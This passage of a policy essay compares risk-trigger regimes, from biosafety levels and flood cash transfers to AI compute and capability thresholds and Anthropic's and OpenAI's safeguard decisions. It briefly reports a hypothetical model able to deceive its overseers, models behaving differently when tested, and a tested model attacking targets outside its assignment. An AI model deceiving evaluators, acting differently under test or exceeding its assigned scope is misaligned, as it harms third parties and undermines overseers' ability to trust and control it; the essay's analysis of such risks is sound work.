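The investigator usually makes the first assessment and has an interest in concluding that the project needs no review. The institution shares that interest because it wants the grant. AI companies face the same conflict of interest when they decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold.

One argument for having investigators make the first assessment is that nobody else knows the experiment as well. A federal panel that tried to screen every proposal would spend most of its time on harmless ones, and would still rely on the investigator's description. The 2024 policy therefore had the institution's committee confirm the assessment and the funding agency verify it. This arrangement works better for projects that investigators flag than for those they don't, although agencies could ask for more information on any proposal.

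The 2026 policy concentrates on the unflagged projects. Investigators must state in writing whether their work is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and an official at their institution certifies that the proposal is truthful. The new review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative statements each year. Even at that maximum, a false statement has a three-in-four chance of escaping the year's audit, so the policy relies heavily on penalties, which include the loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Investigators can also lose funding for failing to recognize dangerous research that they had not anticipated. This threat should make them more careful, but it may also lead them to avoid useful work whose classification is unclear.

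### Biosafety levels

Reviewers decide whether an experiment may go ahead, and its biosafety level determines how people must work once it does. CDC and NIH describe four biosafety levels, an idea Anthropic borrowed for its AI Safety Levels.

| Level | Typical agent | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, basic hygiene |
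| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access; enclosed cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Airflow into the laboratory, double doors, all open work with the agent in cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Exotic, often fatal agents without a reliable vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

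The right biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the agent. Staff can handle blood samples that contain HIV at BSL-2, but they need BSL-3 to grow the virus in large, concentrated batches, because an accident could expose them to far more of it. For a new or hybrid pathogen with no assigned level, the 2024 policy had the institution assess the risk based on the pathogen's known properties, its similarity to other agents and the planned experiment.

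Experts can still disagree about the result. Fouchier and Kawaoka worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions. Canada's public health agency decided in 2012 that viruses like theirs required the highest level of containment, while American authorities continued to allow enhanced BSL-3.

The levels grew out of a precaution that scientists took in 1974, when leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safeguards. NIH's first guidelines, issued in 1976, required stricter containment for experiments with a higher estimated hazard. So a regulator adopted a trigger before anyone had been hurt, although the researchers who did the work had asked for it.

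NIH now plans to replace those guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on October 19, proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. According to a summary by NIH (2026), institutions must currently tell NIH immediately about a clear exposure at BSL-2 or a possible exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The draft would require them to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, any suspected laboratory infection, and any release that could put the surrounding community at risk.

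## Why most trigger regimes watch observed hazards

Most of the older trigger regimes take effect only after something has started to go wrong, whereas reviewers of dual-use biology act on what an experiment might produce. The table sorts the main regimes by what they monitor.

| Regime | Watched variable | Kind of variable | Did a past disaster set the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's 2009 influenza phases | Spread of a new virus | Harm under way | No, though fear of H5N1 shaped the response |
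| WHO's international emergency | An outbreak and its risk of spreading | Harm under way | It has no numerical threshold |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Confirmed deaths | Harm under way | Largely, the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic |
| Austin's Covid-19 stages | Hospital admissions | Harm under way | No, researchers simulated epidemics |
| Corpus Christi's drought stages | Reservoir storage | System state | Unclear |
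| Nuclear emergency action levels | Condition of the reactor's barriers | System state | Partly; Three Mile Island made the scheme binding |
| Bank capital categories | Capital ratios | System state | The thrift failures led to the law |
| Countercyclical buffer | Credit gap | System state | Researchers tested the gap on past banking crises |
| Bank stress tests | Losses in an invented recession | Simulated result | The 2008 crisis led to the first test |
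| Nuclear planning zones | Release that an accident could cause | Simulated result | No, they predate Three Mile Island |
| Chip export controls | Processing performance | Hardware parameter | No |
| Dual-use biology review | Likely effect of an experiment | Anticipated result of research | No, but alarming experiments shaped it |

The first seven regimes respond to a harm or failure already under way, and the other five act in anticipation of one. The majority is small, and grouping the regimes differently could change it. The countercyclical buffer is a borderline case because its trigger is heavy lending, which is already happening but is used as a sign of a crisis that hasn't begun.

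### Calibration, proof and mandate

Officials may wait for harm because they can calibrate a trigger only on events that have already happened. CDC's influenza scores fit this explanation, since nobody has been able to check them against a pandemic and they don't oblige anyone to act. Chip export controls don't fit it, because US officials began requiring licenses at a processing score of 4,800 although no disaster had shown that chips above that level were dangerous.

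A calibrated trigger can fire before harm occurs. For example, the credit gap, which researchers checked against past banking crises, can widen while banks still look healthy. Officials can calibrate a forecast too, as long as the hazard recurs often enough for them to compare warnings with outcomes.

Officials may also prefer observed hazards because they have to defend their decisions to courts and legislatures. A bank's capital category is based on its own quarterly report, so its supervisor doesn't have to defend a forecast in court. The Swiss authorities wrote off Credit Suisse's bonds based on a judgment about whether the bank could survive, and they were still defending that decision more than three years later. Dual-use biology is the exception, since agencies delay experiments because experts think they might lead to harm. They can do this partly because the researcher is asking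 for public money. An agency that used the same forecast to close a privately funded laboratory would probably find its decision harder to defend.

The need for proof better explains why regulators prefer triggers they can measure than why they prefer triggers based on harm. An exporter can read a chip's performance off a data sheet years before anyone misuses the chip, which helps explain why regulators like input metrics.

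Disasters also persuade legislatures to grant new powers. Congress ordered prompt corrective action after the thrift failures, and the NRC turned scattered guidance into binding rules by the end of 1980, the year after Three Mile Island. Disaster relief shows the same influence. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, 2015) notes that humanitarian institutions originally had a mandate to respond only after disasters had occurred. But NIH set containment rules for genetic engineering in 1976, before anyone had been hurt. Regulators who gain powers from one disaster can also act before the next. After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators built stress tests around hypothetical recessions.

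### The cost of a false alarm

An organization that raises a false alarm often loses money or reputation. After 2009, WHO had to answer charges that it had declared a "fake pandemic." The Uganda Red Cross faced the same concern when it planned to fund preparations based on flood forecasts. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes workshops in which disaster managers estimated how often they would accept acting in vain. They would accept it about half the time for handing out water-purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them would not accept even one needless evacuation.

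Nuclear plants don't fit this explanation. A needless General Emergency would be expensive and embarrassing for a plant's owner, but federal rules leave the owner little room to put its reputation first.

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to weigh false alarms against missed ones. As Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*, people should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. That loss should include only what action can still prevent. Suppose a flood would do $200 million of damage and the response costs $10 million. A week ahead, the response could prevent $50 million of the damage, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 20 percent. A trigger that waited for water in the streets would never give a false alarm, but by then the response might prevent only $8 million of damage, which is less than it costs.

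The rule assumes that people heed every warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, drops that assumption. In its simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters issue warnings, so a 60 percent threshold gets 60 percent compliance. If acting costs very little compared with the loss, the rule puts the threshold close to zero, but this model puts it at about 58 percent. Britain's severe-weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings. The model treats all forecast probabilities as equally common, which is unrealistic for rare events. When events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith found that the higher threshold reduces costs by less than 5 percent.

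People who mainly fear a ruinous loss should accept more false alarms than the ordinary rule suggests. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives the example of a hazard that strikes once in 30 days on average, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when forecasters gave false alarms on 8 percent of harmless days, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest when the rate was 23 percent.

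For AI, the result of the cost-loss rule also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion and prevent a $100 billion disaster, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile above a 1 percent chance of disaster if everyone's losses are counted, but only above a 20 percent chance if the developer counts just its own. A developer that decides for itself when to act therefore has a reason to act late, even if it estimates the risk honestly.

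### How early the trigger has to fire

A growing danger leaves less time than a steady one. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *r* months, then

trigger level = danger point / 2^(*r*/*d*).

Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build. If the capability doubles every four months, it will double three times before they are ready, so the trigger must be set a factor of 8 below the danger point. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 3.3. A developer that assumed a seven-month doubling time when the real one was four months would reach the danger point about seven months after the trigger fired, about five months before the safeguards were ready.

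The time between tests adds to the response time. If tests are three months apart, a model could cross the trigger level just after one test and go undetected until the next. The developer would have to allow for 15 months instead of 12, which raises the factor from 8 to about 13 for a four-month doubling time. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would last about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year. If a model tested just below the warning level and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, about two months of that buffer would remain.

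The formula also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. The length of the tasks a model can complete may work, but a percentage score on a set of questions can't double once it passes 50%.

The danger point itself is a guess, because nobody has watched a model reach the point at which it makes a catastrophe likely. That point also moves as people connect new tools to the model or improve their defenses, and tests can understate what the model can do. Suppose the estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, or two doublings, in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a trigger meant to give 12 months' notice would then give anywhere from 4 to 20 months. With a seven-month doubling time, it could give 26 months' notice or fire two months after the danger point.

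### Cash before the flood

In northern Bangladesh, engineers can find the river level at which a flood becomes dangerous by measuring houses. A 2015 survey found that water reaches people's floors, and they start to leave, when the river is about a meter above the government's official danger level, which happens about once in ten years. The Red Cross and the United Nations use this higher level to decide when to send people money before a flood, a practice known as anticipatory action or forecast-based finance.

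The Bangladesh Red Crescent began developing flood triggers in 2015, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025). The UN tried the method on a larger scale in 2020, along the Jamuna River. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes a trigger with two stages:

- **Readiness.** A global model, looking ten days ahead, gives more than a 50 percent chance that the river's flow will stay above 100,000 cubic meters a second for three days. This is roughly a one-in-five-year flood.
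- **Activation.** The national forecasting center predicts, five days ahead, that the river will rise 0.85 meters above the danger level.

The activation threshold is 15 centimeters below the level at which water enters homes, because the five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimeters. A team led by the Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and decided whether the threshold had been met. The UN's emergency fund had approved the plans and written the approval letters beforehand.

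On July 4, 2020, the forecast met the readiness condition, and the fund released its money within four hours. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, began phoning households to check their details. The activation trigger followed on July 11, and the first payments went out on July 14, three days before the predicted peak. WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. The previous year, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the flood's peak.

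#### How good the forecasts were

Hassan compared the global model's river flows with recorded water levels since 1987. The modelled flows reached the readiness level five times, but the river went on to reach the activation level only twice, in 1988 and 2019. The river also reached the activation level in 2013, 2016 and 2017 without any readiness signal. The readiness trigger would therefore have given false alarms in three of its five signals and missed three of the five floods.

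The scheme could tolerate this record because a readiness alarm started only cheap preparations. If no alarm came, the agencies lost five days of preparation, but the fund would still pay when the activation trigger fired. AI companies could similarly use a sensitive early test to start work on safeguards and a stricter one to delay release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already do part of this.

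Preparation can also make up for a short warning. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity* explains that checking so many households delayed the 2020 payments by a couple of days, so the agencies built an up-to-date register before the 2024 season. By then, the readiness trigger had moved to a one-in-ten-year flood, according to Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025). The 2024 activation reached 478,140 people. There was no activation in 2021 or 2022 because the river did not meet the thresholds, according to Anticipation Hub's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*.

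#### Whether the early money helped

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared households that received the 2020 payment with households on the same lists that didn't. WFP paid through a single mobile-payment company and excluded people whose accounts there were inactive or incorrect. Recipients were 62 percent less likely to recall later that they had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months afterward, their children were 5 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. The payments weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't show. The study also compared the payment only with no payment, so it leaves open whether the same money would have done as much good later.

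A randomized trial, *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), dealt with both problems. It assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of the flood's peak or at the standard time, a month or more after it. A few weeks after the flood, before the second group had been paid, households paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and reported less depression and anxiety. The differences disappeared once both groups had been paid.

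The trial is better evidence about speed than about forecasting. In Nepal, the early cash began to arrive two days after the river peaked. Christian and colleagues also chose the recipients before the floods and measured what happened when floods came, so the trial couldn't show how much money a bad forecast would waste.

Anticipatory action is now routine in some places. In 2025 agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). But the funding available for these plans was less than 1 percent of international humanitarian assistance in 2023, according to Development Initiatives' *Falling short*.

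Public bodies can tie money to a forecast, but floods make this unusually easy. Floods recur, so forecasters have a record to check. A false alarm also does little damage, because poor families can still use the cash. A developer that delays a model because of a mistaken test benefits much less from the error.

### AI triggers that wait for an incident

Some proposals for AI would have governments respond to incidents, as observed-hazard regimes do. The main design choice is how much has to go wrong before an event counts as an incident.

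Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a low threshold for reporting AI incidents. Each developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model doesn't threaten national security. Anything that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours. If the case claimed that users couldn't get help with a bioweapon, for example, a working jailbreak would be an incident even if nobody had built a weapon. The proposal draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology, and it most resembles a nuclear plant's barrier matrix, which triggers an alarm when a protection fails. It would miss dangers the developer never thought of, because the case would contain no claims about them.

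Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs cooperation between countries. Three concern how severe the harm is, how far it spreads across borders and whether it can be reversed. But three kinds of event would trigger a response before anyone had confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. A near miss could also lead to an alert if it exposed a weakness that other developers shared.

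Gomez and Machado also compared their criteria with the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and found that some ways of writing rules could miss serious incidents. If a rule requires confirmed harm, a developer whose weights are stolen may have nothing to report, because it can't see what the thief does with them. By the time someone else sees the harm, it may be too late to contain it. Rules that apply to one incident at a time could also miss a campaign of manipulation made up of thousands of conversations, none of them serious enough to count alone.

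Sometimes there may be no clear incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers, but it behaves like a helpful assistant, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. The company keeps using it because a rival might otherwise pull ahead. The paper recommends that the government set triggers for its emergency plans in advance, hold drills, and place inspectors inside AI companies. In this scenario, an inspector who saw the test results would have grounds to act well before anyone filed an incident report.

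Incident triggers suit harms that start small and recur, such as fraud or minor cyberattacks, because early cases give regulators evidence while the damage is still bearable. They are much less useful when the first case does most of the damage. For example, nobody can recall stolen model weights once the thief has copied them. If the first patient triggers the response to a biological attack, doctors may face a similar wait for a vaccine to the one in Congo in 2026, when the best candidate was at least six months from a trial.

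Work on safeguards starts late if it waits for a first incident, even a minor one. With safeguards that take 12 months and a capability that doubles every four months, the newest models would be at eight times the level that caused the incident by the time the safeguards were ready.

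## Computing power or tested capability: two kinds of AI trigger

Most laws on frontier models apply once a developer has used, or plans to use, a set amount of computing power to train a model, even if no incident has occurred. The companies' own policies depend instead on what the model can do. A large model often falls under both kinds of trigger, and researchers disagree about how much to trust either.

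### How to count training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer uses each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This comes to six operations per parameter per token, so

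training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but only about 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in three US state laws.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a calculation based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time.

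The six-operations formula works for models that use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is the right figure because it reflects the arithmetic the chips did. This is well below the EU threshold, whereas counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model well over it.

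The Commission counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training text, including samples the developer discards. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It counts every operation equally, whereas the export-control formula for chips gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that such details aren't critical, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals a little over two months' growth.

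### What the laws require above the threshold

| Law | Threshold | Status at the end of 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, the security of the weights and the results of red-team tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a rebuttable presumption | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
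| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish transparency reports and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026; frameworks and audits due from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers |

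The EU Act uses compute as evidence of capability. Its stricter duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the main test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training the model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that expects to cross this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training starts.

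The developer may try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results, or forecast results if the model isn't finished. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not a reason to exempt the model. The Commission can also impose the duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

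The test compares a model with the best models of its time, so two equally dangerous models could get different results if one was released two years after the other. A company's capability threshold, at least on paper, stays the same until someone changes it.

The state laws define a frontier model by the count itself, so a developer has no presumption to rebut. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train one of the world's largest models without having to publish one.

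California also requires capability thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The state uses compute to decide which models are covered but lets the company decide which capabilities call for action. Illinois and New York probably require such thresholds in their frameworks too. According to Mondaq, Illinois modeled its law on California's, and the core obligations in all three states are closely aligned.

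The EU Act requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but doesn't mention capability thresholds in company frameworks. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls on companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The 2023 US order called only for test results and didn't specify any capability that would oblige a developer to act.

### What a developer can know before training

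A developer plans its use of compute well before it has a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main training run that it was going to cross the threshold. They recommend that it notify the authorities even earlier, when it decides how much compute to use. Early notice gives officials time to prepare, and the developer can secure the weights from the first day of training. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that early notice may not help much in assessing the risk, because there is no model to examine yet.

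Evaluators need at least a partly trained model to test. Before one exists, a developer can forecast performance using scaling laws, which relate training compute to the model's error in predicting text. These forecasts are much less reliable for particular abilities. Heim and Koessler explain that compute is correlated with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, at least in the tests used to measure them. A developer may therefore predict its next model's error quite accurately and still not know whether the model could guide a novice through growing a virus.

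Compute is also much cheaper to measure than capability. Developers already track it to plan their budgets, while a serious test of weapons advice may need specialists and a laboratory. The cost of training also keeps small organizations out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶. This protection is weakening, because the computing a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

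### Verification and hidden abilities

Officials can check a reported compute figure without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both a hardware estimate and one based on the number of parameters, since a large gap between the two would be suspicious. Cloud providers could confirm how much computing a customer used. Officials could also investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. Undeclared training runs would be harder to find, and Erben and colleagues doubt that officials could find them reliably without new legal powers or international agreements.

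An outsider checking a capability evaluation needs access to the model and has to judge whether the testers brought out everything it can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that equals one to two years of progress. Many of these improvements need little extra computing, so they barely change the compute figure, but a tester can at least try them.

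The *International AI Safety Report* warned that a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, but its behavior can't change the number of operations used to train it.

Capability tests also become outdated. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now as an imperfect measure. It argues that benchmarks can't give companies legal certainty because models reach top scores on them, and they go out of use, too quickly. It still asks for an optional route based on capabilities, which would help a developer whose model used a lot of compute but turned out not to be very capable.

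### Getting more capability from less training compute

The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest. With estimates so far apart, officials would find it hard to set a timetable for lowering the threshold.

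DeepSeek reported that the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat that of Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks it used. DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 and needed less than a tenth of the training compute, so it was below the EU threshold that Llama 3.1 exceeded. The comparison is DeepSeek's own, and benchmark scores are a rough guide to capability.

This problem was easier for the old controls on supercomputers, because the computing power needed for a given weapons calculation stayed about the same. With AI, the computing power needed for the dangerous task is also falling.

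#### Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer has a 300-billion-parameter model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²³. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The small model's total is therefore 2.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. It will probably be weaker than the large model, but it may have acquired the abilities that regulators care about.

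Someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the main training run's compute. The most they had seen, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. An outsider who removed a model's refusal training would therefore stay far below the threshold.

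#### Reasoning at run time

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens instead of 500 uses about 20 times as much compute on that answer, but its training compute stays the same. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the 2023 US order imposed any duty based on compute used at run time. He suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do something that would otherwise require 10²⁶, though this hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement.

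The gap is smaller than it first appears because companies also train models to reason, and that training counts toward the threshold. Run-time compute also costs money with each use, so a novice may be unable to afford an ability that depends on thousands of attempts. A state or a large criminal group could afford it more easily.

Regulators could monitor how people use models, but this would raise more serious privacy concerns than counting training compute. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict run-time use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

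### Using compute to decide which models to test

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. They recommend using it first to choose which models to examine, and then using evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same approach. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it does a full ecological assessment, and the EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million users a month.

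Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold used as a filter. Their reply is convincing for a law that uses compute only to start an inquiry, since a harmless model above the threshold can still pass its tests. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter would miss.

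A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

share of dangerous models caught = share above the compute threshold × share of those that tests identify.

If 90 percent of dangerous models are above the threshold and tests identify 80 percent of those, the two steps together catch 72 percent. If better algorithms reduce the share above the threshold to 50 percent, the two steps catch only 40 percent, even with equally good tests. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could make up for some of this loss if officials learn about those models in time.

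#### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest keeping the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, to spare local firms.

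*The Closing Window* argues instead that the threshold must fall if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The disagreement is largely about what the threshold is for. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, because a regulator that wants to see new capabilities first should follow the largest models and raise it, while one that wants to keep track of a known danger should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Lowering it will leave the regulator with many more models to check.

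The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. An internal note from early 2026 made the compute review a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Raising it to 10²⁶ might help only briefly, since Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

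### Did the two triggers come from different traditions?

The two kinds of trigger may exist because compute thresholds come from export control and industrial regulation, where officials are used to measuring equipment, while capability thresholds come from AI safety researchers. The history gives this some support. US export controls had rated computers by their operations per second for decades. The 2023 order also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined partly by their speed. BIS, the export-control office, drafted rules for collecting these reports.

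The authorship of the main papers fits the explanation much less well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote their defense of compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with large-scale harm from advanced AI. That same year, also at the Centre, Koessler was lead author of the paper that recommended capability thresholds as the main basis for companies' decisions. One of her co-authors, Markus Anderljung, had suggested compute thresholds in 2023. Heim later co-wrote the study that advised the Commission's research service. These researchers proposed the two triggers for different stages of the same process. Anthropic's first policy also combined them, by tying its tests to growth in effective compute.

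Compute thresholds were also an awkward fit with European industrial regulation. CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation, explains that lawmakers originally built the AI Act around how people use AI systems, whatever the technology, and added the thresholds after ChatGPT and similar models appeared. CERRE considers this a significant departure from the original design. In the United States, export-control officials applied a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to model weights in January 2025, more than a year after the executive order had used the same number. A 2026 US order, however, uses a cyber benchmark instead of a compute threshold.

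Export control probably made it easier for officials to accept a threshold based on arithmetic. But its formulas rated machines by their speed. Much of the case for instead counting the operations in a training run, and using the total to decide which models to test, came from researchers worried about advanced AI. Their papers don't show who chose the number in the 2023 order, so export-control officials may have influenced that choice more than the published record suggests.

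## What happens when an AI threshold is reached

Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their safeguards for a dangerous capability in 2025, before either company was sure that a model had it.

### Acting when the tests are unclear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with ASL-3 protections. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Part of the evidence came from a small trial similar to Karnofsky's ideal experiment. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some also with a version of the model that lacked safeguards. The second group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high. The trial couldn't settle the question, because acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good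 plan.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic added programs called classifiers, which block answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls. It announced no delay, probably because it had prepared much of this work beforehand. Anthropic said in its own review that the policy had sped up the ASL-3 safeguards, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Eight days before the release, the company had also made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring security against the most sophisticated insiders or those working for a state.

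OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. Management decided, on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group, to treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI released it with safeguards that included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its conversations and banning users who broke the rules.

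On February 5, 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI designated High in cybersecurity. The system card again describes the designation as a precaution. The company monitored use and reserved some cyber work for vetted users. Subscribers got the model immediately, while developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait.

In all three cases the company acted because it couldn't rule out the capability, as Karnofsky had recommended. The precaution was fairly easy to take, though, because the safeguards were ready or nearly ready.

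### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had less guidance when it approached its Critical level because its framework had not worked out the response. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level. It began a limited rollout two days later.

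The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported test results that help explain this caution. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs without anyone asking it to, according to The Next Web. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

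The rollout came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI paused some work in that time, but the Critical designation mainly determined who could use which abilities.

### One weapons threshold but not the next

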